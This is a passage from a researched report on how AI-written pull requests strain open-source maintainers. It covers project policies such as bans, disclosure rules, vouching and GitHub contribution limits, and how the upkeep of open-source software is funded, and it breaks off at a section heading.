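In the same survey, 64% of maintainers at large projects said reviews now take longer, which is a reason to doubt that this has happened there. Both answers can be honest, since a maintainer may finish a simple review in half the time with AI and then spend an extra hour on a long submission whose author can't explain it. Respondents may also have compared different things, because the 40% saving comes from using AI to review, while the longer reviews result from other people using AI to write. Without timings, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

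### Two maintainers who are glad of AI

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, in which people type commands. He estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. De Icaza (2026) recalls in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that early AI-written fixes were often wrong, patching symptoms rather than causes. Over the past year, they have mostly been "in the right ballpark".

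He is grateful for them. People used to report bugs, which he fixed if he had a free evening. Now they send a fix with the report, and even a flawed fix gives him a place to start and proof that somebody has a real problem. He considers these submissions a better guide to what needs doing than his own wish list.

De Icaza runs a change through AI reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI before reading it line by line. He says they routinely find design flaws, rare side effects and departures from terminal standards that would take him hours to trace. He passes the findings on to the contributor, or fixes the code himself if the contributor has disappeared and the bug is critical. He uses the same tools on his own code. He decides what belongs in the library himself, and contributors who answer his comments with a chatbot's output still infuriate him.

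Balter uses AI mainly to write code that he then reviews. His WordPress plugin runs on more than 2,000 sites, including the UK Ministry of Justice's intranet, but it had once gone 14 months without a release. By 7 November 2026, it had received 756 commits that year, more than in any previous year. AI agents working for him made 478 of them, or about 11 a week. If he spent five minutes reading each of the agents' commits, that would have taken him just under an hour a week.

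Both men wrote about their own successes, and a maintainer who tried the same thing and gave up is less likely to publish an essay about it. But their accounts are specific and fit the measurements. Modern AI reviewers catch many bugs that people miss, and they work best on the small, self-contained changes that a library or plugin tends to receive.

SwiftTerm also has advantages that many projects lack. De Icaza, like Balter, has known his code for years, so he can quickly tell a good AI comment from a bad one. He can't decide how much AI-written code arrives, as Balter can, but he says the people who send him fixes ran into the bug while using SwiftTerm and wanted it fixed. They have more reason to check that the fix works than someone who wants an accepted pull request to show an employer. Terminal programs also have published standards that an AI reviewer can check the code against.

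De Icaza pays for the AI reviews himself. The average project in Afroz and colleagues' sample received 28 pull requests a week, and reviewing them all at $2.97 each would cost about $4,300 a year. Using GPT-5.6 Luna would reduce that to about $900, but it would miss more bugs. Either would be easy for a company to afford but too expensive for many volunteers.

Large projects struggle most to get the same benefit. Carter writes that people working alone or in small teams often save time with AI straight away, while the pressure grows on bigger projects. De Icaza sympathises with their maintainers and thinks they need better review tools and contributors who take responsibility for their work. But he concedes that reviewing this way is difficult on a large project when a few core maintainers are already overstretched.

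## How do projects limit AI-made submissions, and what do the limits cost?

Maintainers who can't review every submission, even with AI's help, have to reduce how many they receive. They can ban AI-written code, but a ban only affects people who admit to using AI or get caught. Closing every pull request from a stranger is much easier to enforce, but it also turns away people who might have become maintainers.

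Outright bans are fairly uncommon. In the Linux Foundation's 2026 survey, about a third of respondents said their projects formally allow AI, and one in ten reported a ban. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) gives a similar share from Open Source Says No, a website that tracks the AI policies of popular projects and widely used infrastructure. Of the 221 projects the site listed on 20 November, 24 ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accept them on conditions such as disclosure or review by a person. Robles and German found a higher share of bans, about one in five.

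### Bans

Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct*, as of July 2026, excludes AI-generated content, "whether it be code or prose", from the project's repositories and chat rooms. Contributors may not use a language model to correct spelling, translate, brainstorm or find bugs, and may not discuss using chatbots in those spaces. People who don't write English can post in their own language and leave the translation to readers. The version Willison (2026) quoted in April was shorter and covered only issues, pull requests and comments.

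Willison also describes an improvement that Zig may have missed because of its ban. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that was then written in Zig, keep their own modified copy of the language. They used it to make Bun compile four times faster, but said they did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. However, a Zig core contributor later explained why the project wouldn't have accepted the change anyway, so the ban may have made no difference in this case.

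A project loses less by banning AI-written pull requests if it already receives more pull requests than it can review. *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy* quotes Zig defending its policy partly on the grounds that successful projects eventually reach this point. For example, a project that receives 80 pull requests a month and has time to review 50 can refuse 20 AI-written ones and still review 50. It loses only if some of those 20 were better than the ones it reviewed instead.

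In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, voted 358 to 144 to change its terms of use. According to OMG! Ubuntu (2026), the new terms exclude any project whose code is "mostly" the work of generative AI. Codeberg gives cost as one reason. A type of storage drive that it once bought for €700 now costs €3,700, and some projects with one developer and almost no users take up more resources than its largest community projects. In August, another code host, SourceHut (2026), announced that it would change its terms too.

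Codeberg's rule does little to reduce review work directly, because it applies to whole projects. It is unlikely to affect maintainers who accept some AI-written contributions. But Codeberg also says that people who send AI-written work to projects that forbid it may no longer be welcome, so maintainers there may get some help enforcing their bans.

The word "mostly" is also hard to apply. An agent might write 600 of a project's 1,000 lines, and the owner might later rewrite 200 of those by hand. The AI share is then 60% if the rewritten lines still count as AI's work, and 40% if they don't. Codeberg says it won't spend much time scanning for violations. Its informal guidelines give more weight to whether a project has an active community and how much storage and computing it uses.

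In August 2026, the developers of Debian, a Linux-based operating system assembled by volunteers, voted against banning AI-made contributions. They ranked eight proposals and "none of the above". According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the strictest ban needed three times as many votes as "none of the above" but lost to it by 257 to 144. A milder proposal would have kept AI output out of Debian but let contributors use AI for research and analysis. It beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost by 251 to 139 to the winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which lets contributors use AI but requires them to understand, review and test what they submit.

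Those who drafted Debian's strictest proposal conceded that enforcement could be difficult and said they would trust people to comply in good faith. That is reasonable among developers who know each other, but much less likely to work with strangers. The Python library click had a ban, yet it received the second-most slop pull requests of the projects in the Namur study. A ban can still save time, because a maintainer who is confident that a submission breaks the rule can close it without checking whether the code works.

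### Disclosure

The Linux kernel's developers asked contributors to disclose AI use, but gave up within a year. Sasha Levin had pushed for a written AI policy at their 2025 summit. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), he promised to write one but didn't commit to enforcing it. The policy came out with Linux 7.0 and called for an "Assisted-by" line, naming the AI tool and model, on any change made with AI's help.

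In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* complained that naming the model in the "Assisted-by" line gave software companies free advertising and maintainers little or no information. His change shortened the requested line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model) in the September version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page. By 5 November, the request for the line was gone from the page.

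Levin himself proposed the removal. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the run-up to Linux 7.3 carried the tag. Many contributors didn't know about it, and others deliberately left it out. The 10% doesn't show how many people complied, because nobody knows how many used AI. If AI helped with 12% of the commits, most of those commits were tagged, but if it helped with half, only a fifth were. Kernel developers believed that AI use was much wider than the tags suggested, so maintainers could infer very little from a missing tag.

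Contributors also have a reason not to disclose that they used AI, because disclosure can lead to a longer review, as a mentor in Xing and colleagues' study found. Maintainers then do their extra checking on submissions from the more honest contributors.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that removing the line will make it hard to tell whether AI-written code is responsible if the kernel gets worse. The post quotes an LWN report that maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but in the cover letter that comes with it rather than in the permanent change history. The objection is fair, but the old tags would have been a poor basis for measuring the effect of AI-written code. If most AI-assisted commits had no tag, the untagged code would have been a mixture of AI-assisted and human-written code, not a human-written sample to compare against.

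The kernel still requires a person to review all AI-generated code, certify that it meets the licensing rules and take full responsibility for it. The same page has instructions for AI tools that find bugs. A tool must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, state what it could not test, and leave submission to a person. A contributor's agent can read these instructions before it starts, so they may prevent some bad reports without any work from maintainers, but only if the contributor points the agent at them.

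### Agreement before code

Ghostty's developers tried to control which work people start. On 22 January 2026, the developer mitchellh (2026) announced that outsiders could submit AI-generated work only for "accepted issues", meaning problems the maintainers had already agreed to address. The project would immediately close any other AI-generated pull request from outsiders. He estimated that careless use of AI had increased the number of bad submissions at least tenfold, and apologised for the rule.

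That rule still required maintainers to recognise AI-written work. Ghostty's contribution guide now requires newcomers to go through a vouching system, whether or not they use AI. A first-time contributor opens a discussion, written "in your own voice", that briefly explains the planned change and the reason for it. If a maintainer approves by commenting "!vouch", the contributor can submit pull requests. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone without this approval.

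A maintainer can assess a short request to contribute faster than finished code. Suppose 20 newcomers want to contribute in a month and each pull request would take half an hour to review, or ten hours in total. With vouching, a maintainer might spend three minutes on each request, or one hour in total, and approve half of them. Reviewing the ten pull requests that follow takes another five hours, for a total of six. Newcomers who are turned down also save time if they ask before writing any code.

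The same system can also permanently exclude people. Ghostty puts people who submit bad work that is clearly AI-made on a public "denouncement list", which blocks their future contributions. Other projects may use the list too, so one maintainer's mistake could get a beginner blocked from several projects. Ghostty's maintainers are exempt from the AI rules because they have already shown good judgment.

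A contributor can ask a chatbot to write the vouch request. Vouching also does little against a patient attacker. Chiang points out that the attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm published their malicious releases from accounts that people already trusted. A vouched newcomer's code therefore still needs the same security review.

Some projects let newcomers submit small changes freely and require prior approval only for large ones. Godot (2026), a game engine project, calls review its largest bottleneck. Its new policy requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before adding a feature or significantly reorganising code, but not before fixing bugs or improving documentation. webpack, a tool for packaging website code, advises newcomers to begin with small changes that they fully understand. These rules leave newcomers a way to earn trust,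 though people using AI agents also tend to take the easy bugs first.

### Closing pull requests to outsiders

The developers of tldraw, an online whiteboard, went further. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) wrote on 17 January 2026 that the project would soon start automatically closing all pull requests from external contributors. He blamed an influx of low-quality AI pull requests but did not object to AI itself, and he also writes code with AI tools. Outsiders could still report bugs and join discussions. According to AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions*, the measure was meant to last until GitHub gave projects better control over who could contribute.

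GitHub then added several controls, but in September Latent Space still listed tldraw among the projects that refuse outside pull requests. Their maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the code. This makes sense if the hard part is knowing what to change. When an agent can write a fix in minutes, a stranger's code saves the maintainer little time, but a clear bug report is still just as useful. De Icaza, however, finds that even a flawed fix for SwiftTerm gives him a place to start.

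The table shows the controls GitHub offers, as Chiang describes them. Collaborators are people a project has allowed to change its code directly.

| Date in 2026 | What a maintainer can do | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Available by 12 February | Turn off pull requests | Nobody |
| Available by 12 February | Let only collaborators open pull requests | Collaborators |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests each user can have open at once | Collaborators and anyone on a list of trusted contributors |
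| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues | Collaborators |
| 28 October | Exempt people from the June limit automatically | Users with old enough accounts or enough merged pull requests in the project |

These controls apply whether or not someone used AI, so maintainers don't have to guess. The limit on open pull requests is the least restrictive. If a project sets it at two, someone with an AI agent can't open 15 in an evening, and a newcomer with one careful fix is unaffected. But the limit doesn't stop 15 strangers from sending one each, so it won't help with most one-time contributors. Drafts don't count towards the limit, which matters little if maintainers ignore drafts until their authors mark them as ready.

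Restricting who can open issues could harm a project more than restricting pull requests. Many users who find bugs can't write code, and Chiang considers issues the main way for them to report problems. Closing both to outsiders saves maintainers time, but they may hear about fewer bugs.

### What people say they would adopt

Afroz and colleagues also studied how projects respond to AI-made submissions by interviewing 11 maintainers, whom they found through their own contacts and those maintainers' recommendations. From the interviews, they identified 11 strategies and judged how much effort each would take. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each strategy in their projects. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

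| Strategy | Effort | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Use stricter automated tests | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
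| Flag risky submissions by signs such as account age | Medium | 58% |
| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or a member's endorsement | High | 39% |
| Rotate triage duty or invite the community to help | High | 34% |

Strategies that take more effort have less support. Every low-effort strategy has at least 63% support, while every high-effort one has less than 50%. Rotating triage may rank last because projects have nobody to rotate.

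These answers show how willing respondents are to adopt a strategy, but not whether it reduces work or keeps quality up. In the survey, 44% said they were "very likely" to require disclosure of AI use, more than for any other strategy, yet the kernel's developers found that they couldn't rely on it. Fewer than half of respondents were likely to adopt AI reviewers, but these might work better, since the best ones now find many bugs that people miss. One interviewee said that language models are very poor at detecting other language models, but an AI reviewer can find a bug without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the code.

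curl shows how stricter tests can work in practice. Its developers run about 200 automated jobs on each pull request, and Stenberg says that no person needs to spend time on one until it passes them all. He says pull requests have therefore not been a problem for curl, even while false security reports were. A small project would find this hard to copy, because someone has to write that many tests, and passing them doesn't show that anyone needs the change.

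### When maintainers reject handwritten work

Any rule that treats AI-written work differently can hurt people who didn't use AI. Codeberg reports that people who put effort into analysing a problem are increasingly accused of using a language model. Some people who do use models tell them to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, which makes reviewers more suspicious of everyone. In a mailing-list discussion of the kernel's disclosure rule, one developer wrote that a submission can have many signs of AI use but "there is no definite proof", and that people can deny it.

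A maintainer should trust her suspicions less when a ban deters most AI-written pull requests, because more of the ones she suspects will be handwritten. Suppose she rejects every pull request she suspects is AI-written, and she suspects eight in ten AI-written ones and one in ten handwritten ones. If 40 of 100 pull requests are AI-written, she rejects 32 of those and 6 of the 60 handwritten ones, so about one rejection in six is a mistake. If she then announces a ban and only 10 of the next 100 are AI-written, she rejects 8 of those and 9 of the 90 handwritten ones, so more than half of her rejections are mistakes.

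A well-known contributor can usually clear up a false accusation because maintainers have seen their earlier work, but a newcomer has no such record. This is a good reason to prefer rules that maintainers can apply without guessing, such as a limit on open pull requests or a requirement to discuss a change first. Torvalds avoids the problem differently. In the kernel's October debate, he argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested forbidding compilers as well, according to Linuxiac. But somebody still has to spend time checking whether a developer understands the code.

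### Do the limits shut out future maintainers?

Afroz and colleagues warn that closing a project to outsiders gives maintainers immediate relief but loses newcomers, some of whom would have taken over as maintainers years later. The researchers compare this to protecting a server from an attack by turning it off.

People who defend strict limits reply that exhausted maintainers leave too. On the mailing list that Afroz and colleagues studied, one mentor said several Python organisations were taking a year off from mentoring because of burnout. Debian's strictest proposal also disputed that every newcomer is a future maintainer, arguing that people who depend on AI don't learn how Debian works and so can't replace a developer who burns out.

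Both sides have a point, because strict limits and overwork can each reduce the number of maintainers. Suppose a project has six maintainers who stay for six years on average, so it needs one new maintainer a year. If one newcomer in 50 eventually becomes a maintainer, the project needs 50 newcomers a year. If strict limits cut that to 25, the project will eventually have only three maintainers. It will also end up with three if it keeps all 50 newcomers but overwork makes maintainers leave after three years instead of six.

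Burnout can make a maintainer quit this month, but if newcomers take three years to become maintainers and a project closes to outside contributors in 2026, the loss won't show until 2029. A project with one or two maintainers may have to deal with burnout first. Permanent closure is riskier for a large project, which could look healthy for years while nobody is learning to run it.

Afroz and colleagues overstate how far projects have moved towards closure. They cite the popularity of stricter tests and of closing submissions that show obvious warning signs, but neither has to keep newcomers out. A beginner can run the tests, read the failures and try again. Projects such as tldraw and the note-taking app Joplin are more serious examples. In *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, Joplin's maintainers say they will close newcomers' pull requests without review. They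 cite limited time for review and maintenance and don't mention AI. Someone who had contributed for a year replied to ask whether he could continue.

Afroz and colleagues' own counts end in December 2025, a few weeks before Ghostty and tldraw announced their rules, so they can't settle the argument. They show that one-time contributors were already having more trouble getting pull requests merged by then, so it would be hard to blame any later fall in the number of newcomers on the new limits alone.

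curl offers a little evidence from 2026. Its team restricted security reports but kept accepting pull requests from anyone, and it merged code from more people than in any earlier year. That total includes people who had contributed before, and it comes from a single famous project. Still, curl's team managed to restrict the submissions that were overwhelming it without driving away people who wanted to send code.

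## Who pays for the upkeep of open-source software?

Limits on submissions reduce the work to fit the time maintainers have. Paying maintainers could give them more time, but most users of open-source software never pay, as Zorz notes in his report on the ACM paper. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

The upkeep of open-source software can go unfunded even when every user would gain if they all paid. Imagine that 500 companies use a library that needs $50,000 of upkeep a year, and that each would lose $1,000 a year if the library decayed. Together they would lose $500,000, ten times the cost of the upkeep, which they could cover by paying $100 each. But a company that keeps its $100 can still use the library if the other 499 pay, and if the others don't pay, its $100 won't save the library. Each company therefore does better by not paying.

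A company with enough at stake is an exception. If one of the 500 alone would lose $80,000, it gains by paying the whole bill, even though the others benefit for free. This helps explain why large firms employ people to work on the software they depend on most. Projects that thousands of companies each use a little are the most likely to be underfunded.

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) cites studies that compare open source to overgrazed common land. The comparison fits maintainers' limited time better than it fits the code, because extra downloads don't wear out a library, but each extra pull request or security report takes time that the maintainer can't spend on another. AI coding tools increase the demand for that time.

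### What the Harvard estimate measures

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, of Harvard Business School and the University of Toronto, estimated that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without open source, according to The Stack. They valued open source by what it would cost to replace, using the Constructive Cost Model to estimate from the length of a program's code how much work it took to write, then multiplying that work by programmers' wages. Rewriting all widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion. The researchers then assumed that every firm would have to write its own version of whatever it uses, which raises the total to $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much.

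The multiple of 3.5 comes from adding that total, $8.8 trillion, to what firms already spend on software. If they spend about $3.5 trillion a year, the sum is $12.3 trillion, or 3.5 times as much. But firms would write the replacements only once, so the multiple applies only to the year in which they did so.

The total also depends heavily on the assumptions. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the study's range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Even the low end may be too high, because firms would look for something cheaper than writing everything themselves. If 1,000 firms need a library that costs $200,000 to write, the method counts $200 million. But one company could write the library and sell it to all of them for $1,000 each, or $1 million in total. AI coding tools have probably made replacements cheaper too.

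The study is still good evidence that users get far more from open source than they pay for it, though it doesn't measure what upkeep costs or what maintainers earn. About 5% of the developers, nearly 3,000 people, produced 96% of the value, according to The Decoder's *Study*. Paying 3,000 people $150,000 each would cost $450 million a year, about 0.005% of $8.8 trillion. Many of them presumably have employers who pay them already, and the people who wrote valuable code aren't always the ones who maintain it now. But the cost of upkeep looks small next to what users gain, so the main difficulty is getting users to share it.

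### What the two foundations do with their money

The ACM authors show how uneven the funding is by comparing the Linux Foundation's 2024 income of $292,217,236 with the Apache Software Foundation's $2,379,402, or 0.8% of that amount. Both figures match the foundations' own reports, though the Linux Foundation's is a forecast and Apache's covers the financial year 2023/24. The table draws on the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) and the Apache Software Foundation's *FY2024 Annual Report* (2024).

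| | Linux Foundation | Apache Software Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $292.2 million | $2.38 million |
| Largest source | Memberships and donations, $125.1 million | Sponsorship programme, $1.94 million |
| Spending | $299.7 million | $2.16 million |
| Largest cost | Project support, $193.7 million | Infrastructure, $1.48 million |

Nearly a third of the Linux Foundation's income came from training courses, certificates and events, which cost money to provide. Leaving out income from training and events at both foundations barely changes the comparison, since the Linux Foundation still took in almost a hundred times as much as the other.

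Neither income figure measures what maintainers receive. The Linux Foundation spent $6.8 million, or 2.3% of its budget, on the Linux kernel. It employs Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, so some of its money pays maintainers, but the accounts don't separate salaries from other costs. "Project support" is an even broader category than kernel spending.

Apache's accounts have no entry for paying people to write or review code. More than 8,400 committers, who are allowed to change code directly, contributed to over 320 projects. If Apache had divided its entire income equally among them, each would have received about $283. Apache spends most of its money on shared services. In the accounts for 2025/26, infrastructure spending falls from $1.46 million to $0.11 million and there is a new $1.58 million entry for staff, which suggests that the infrastructure entry had mostly been wages for the people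 who run those services.

A company can pay an engineer a full salary to maintain an Apache project without any of that money passing through the foundation, so Apache's small income doesn't show that its maintainers work for nothing. The comparison shows that one foundation is far richer than the other, but it is weak evidence of whether either one's projects have enough people.

Part of the gap may come from what payers get in return. Sponsorship buys a board seat in one project and a logo on a page in another, according to *What does open source sponsorship buy* (Robertson, 2026). A board seat gets around the free-rider problem because only companies that pay get one. At Apache, a sponsor can't simply buy a vote, because individual members elect the board and choose new members for their work on the projects.

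The Linux Foundation (2025) forecast an income of $311.3 million for 2025, with $8.4 million going to the kernel. The Apache Software Foundation's income rose by 86% in a year to $3.87 million, according to its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026). A $1.5 million contribution from Anthropic explains most of the rise. Apache spent $2.51 million that year, so most of the increase was still unspent at the end of it.

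### How many maintainers get paid

The best-known figures on maintainers' pay are from mid-2024, before most of the growth in agents' submissions. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them and published the results in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. In the survey, 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that this 60% was made up of 44% of respondents who would have liked to be paid and 16% who would not.

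Of the respondents, 24% did the work as part of a salaried job and 25% received donations. Some had more than one source of income. Others called themselves unpaid despite having a little income, since only 47% reported receiving nothing.

The true share of unpaid maintainers may be higher than 60%, because about one respondent in five received money from Tidelift itself, far more than one would expect in a random sample. The survey also doesn't measure how much of the work unpaid maintainers do. A salaried maintainer who reviews for 30 hours a week does as much reviewing as ten hobbyists who each do three hours, so most maintainers could be unpaid even if paid people did most of the reviewing.

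### Employers and sponsors

Companies have been the main source of money for open source, according to Domenech Burin. They pay membership fees to foundations, sponsor developers, or let employees contribute during working hours. A salary is the most useful of these to a maintainer who wants to review code full time, but the employer can stop paying it for reasons unrelated to the project.

In August 2020, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, laid off many employees, including people who worked on the Rust programming language. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) documents a sharp drop in contributions from Mozilla email addresses, though some of those contributors may have continued under new addresses. Contributions across the wider Rust community also seem to have grown more slowly after the layoffs, although other things changed in 2020 too.

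A project with a single sponsor is especially vulnerable. pgBackRest, a backup tool for the PostgreSQL database, had one maintainer, who warned in 2026 that its future was in doubt. Several companies then agreed to fund it together, according to OSS Funded (2026), a weekly newsletter. Companies can evidently share the cost of maintaining software once they believe the work will otherwise stop, but a maintainer has to be close to stopping before they do.

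GitHub Sponsors lets people and companies pay maintainers directly, either monthly or once. Payments have passed $100 million since 2019, and more than 70,000 maintainers and organisations have received support, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. The most recent $10 million came in over five months, a rate of $24 million a year. Shared equally among 70,000 recipients, that would be about $340 each per year.

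Many of those recipients may no longer have a sponsor. In *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026) collected the public profiles of 49,148 users and organisations over 72 hours and found 7,343 that were receiving sponsorship. Their data exclude one-time payments, which disappear from the public count. Even if the whole $24 million went to those 7,343, they would average about $3,300 a year. Some receive much more. Caleb Porzio told GitHub that sponsorships let him quit his job and work full time on his web development tools, Livewire and Alpine.js. With such a low average and some recipients far above it, most people must get too little to give up any paid work.

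Companies could raise these sums. In 2022 they supplied nearly 40% of the money, and the average company sponsorship was almost 15 times as large as the average individual one. The software company Sentry raised its yearly open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million in October 2026 and split it among maintainers and foundations, according to *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (Miricioiu, 2026).

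### Public money

Governments can avoid the free-rider problem because taxes are compulsory. Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and the Sovereign Tech Agency now runs it. The fund looks for software that many other programs need. Its contracts list the work each project has to do, last between 6 and 24 months, and are worth at least €50,000, with no upper limit. By July 2026 the fund had 187 projects, and it is putting more than €1.2 million into KDE, a group that makes desktop software for Linux, over 2026 and 2027, according to OSS Funded's *Issue #8* (2026).

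The agency also has a fellowship that pays individual developers, and a programme for finding and fixing serious security flaws. The fellowship is closer to what an overworked reviewer needs because it funds a person rather than a list of tasks.

Supporters want a similar fund for the whole European Union. Linux Foundation Europe and the policy group OpenForum Europe discussed the proposal at the European Parliament on 28 January 2026, according to a February newsletter from the Linux Foundation (2026). German taxpayers currently pay for software that all of Europe uses, so a European fund would spread the cost more fairly, though the rest of the world would still benefit without paying. Governments are also big users of open source. Joost de Valk argues, in a summary by OSS Funded, that Europe's plan to prefer open source when it buys software needs matching investment in maintainers. Without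 that investment, the plan could bring projects more users but no additional help.

### What AI companies have pledged

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. The foundation cites the large number of automated security findings as a reason for the grants. Several of the donors sell the AI tools that produce such findings, so they are voluntarily funding a small part of the work that their products create for maintainers.

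The $12.5 million is small for the task. It would employ about 83 people for one year at $150,000 each. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, hopes to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. Split among 200,000 projects, the money comes to $62.50 each, so most can benefit only through shared tools and experts, not pay for their maintainers. Kroah-Hartman said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem", and that maintainers need help sorting the reports.

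By June, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat had announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment to securing open-source software with AI, according to OSS Funded. That is 400 times the March sum, but the two are hard to compare because IBM and Red Hat sell software and support, and could spend the money on their own engineers and products as well as on outside maintainers. If their engineers send finished fixes to projects, maintainers will have fewer fixes to write but more to review.

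In September, several firms promised more money for package registries, the services that distribute releases. *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that OpenSSF had called the existing funding inadequate because infrastructure and security costs were rising. These payments keep downloads working and make it harder to spread malicious packages, but they don't pay anyone to review pull requests.

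Smaller grants can matter more to a single project. FLOSS/fund's *Funding for Free and Open Source projects* describes a scheme through which the Indian stockbroker Zerodha gives up to $1 million a year. Its first round gave $325,000 to nine projects, an average of about $36,000 each. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps for Android phones, later received $50,000. A grant of that size could pay a project's only volunteer for a day or two of work a week for a year.

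### What funded projects achieved

In Tidelift's survey, paid maintainers spent more of their time on security than unpaid ones and were 55% more likely to follow recognised security practices. Pay may explain the difference, but companies are also more likely to pay people who maintain important software, where security matters most.

Research on donations gives mixed results. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) cites a study in which donations did not consistently lead to more development. Hiltz and Ghaleb cite another that links sponsorship to more activity on GitHub, but busy developers are also easier for sponsors to notice.

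Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, tried to separate the effect of the agency's funding from such differences. She compared 12 repositories belonging to four early recipients (curl, the programming language Fortran, and the package services of the languages Python and Ruby) with 62 unfunded repositories that had similar numbers of users and dependent packages. She used a statistical model to estimate how activity in the unfunded repositories changed over time and how closely each funded repository had followed those changes before its contract. From this, she projected each funded repository's activity without the money.

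The table shows the gap between the projection and what happened. The last three percentages were converted from estimates she gives only on a logarithmic scale.

| Measure | Estimated effect of funding | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | Yes |
| Merged pull requests | +176% | Yes |
| Commits | +144% | Yes |
| New pull requests | +138% | Yes |
| Closed issues | +127% | No |
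| Contributors | +3% | No |
| Releases | −48% | No |

Someone has to accept each merged pull request, so the funding apparently paid for some reviewing as well as writing. The number of contributors hardly changed, which suggests that people already on the projects did more work. But the funded work also produced many of the pull requests that needed review. By these estimates, a project that used to receive 100 pull requests a quarter and merge 60 would receive about 238 and merge about 166, leaving about 72 unmerged instead of 40.

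Domenech Burin correctly concludes that there is no evidence of faster progress through the backlog of issues, but her data don't rule it out. The estimate for closed issues is almost as large as the one for new pull requests, but it is too uncertain to be statistically significant. All the estimates are rough, as she acknowledges, and they come from four well-known projects whose contracts required different things. She also works for the agency whose fund she is evaluating, which gives her some interest in a good result, though she reports the disappointing measures alongside the others.

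Other funders mostly count outputs. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund led to 191 new CVEs and the repair of more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords published by mistake, according to a summary on daily.dev. Those repairs are useful, but without a comparison group it's unclear how many would have happened anyway. At an early 2026 conference on measuring open-source projects, panellists said that many corporate funders give little attention to measuring impact (Dawn, 2026, *Funding Open Source Sustainability at CHAOSScon and FOSDEM*).

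### Why money is slow to become review time

Funders can check that a feature was delivered much more easily than they can check a year of patient reviewing, so grants tend to favour defined pieces of work. The German contract for Python's package service was mainly for new features, while curl's covered 122 known bugs as well as support for newer versions of a web protocol. Bug fixes can reduce later work, but a new feature usually adds upkeep, which may continue long after the contract ends. A feature that takes two hours a week to maintain will take about 500 hours over five years.

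Hiring a reviewer also takes up maintainers' time at first, because they have to teach the newcomer about the code, its users and the reasons for old decisions. If a maintainer who reviews for ten hours a week spends four of those hours training a new colleague for six months, the project loses 104 hours of review. If the colleague then reviews for 15 hours a week, the project makes up the loss in seven weeks. A six-month contract would end just as the colleague became useful, while a 24-month contract would give the project a net gain of more than 1,000 hours. Six months is only an illustration, and an experienced contributor might need a few weeks, but short grants are clearly a poor fit for this kind of hiring.

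Building trust also takes time. A project that lets a new employee merge code relies on that person's honesty, and the xz backdoor showed how dangerous misplaced trust can be. Paying an existing maintainer avoids the training and most of this risk.

However, the existing maintainer may not have time for paid work. Someone with a full-time job can't usually give up one day a week for $3,300 a year, and a €50,000 contract may require six months' leave, which an employer is free to refuse. Others, like the 16% in Tidelift's survey, don't want to be paid at all. Payment turns a hobby into an obligation, with deadlines and reports. Dawn's account of the conference mentions maintainers who would rather not think about money, and communities that struggle to decide who should get it.

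Money can still help these maintainers if it pays for something other than their time. The German contract for Ruby's package service included automation, clearer tools and safer default settings to reduce maintainers' repetitive work. If such changes save a volunteer two hours a week, she can spend those hours on reviews without leaving her job, and the time savings can continue after the contract ends.

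## Does AI weaken the reasons for maintaining open-source software?

Many maintainers work without a wage because the project brings them customers, a reputation, feedback from users, a chance to learn, or companionship. Most of these benefits come from people who visit the project. Fewer people need to visit when an AI tool can choose a library, read its documentation and write the code that uses it.

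### What maintainers get in return

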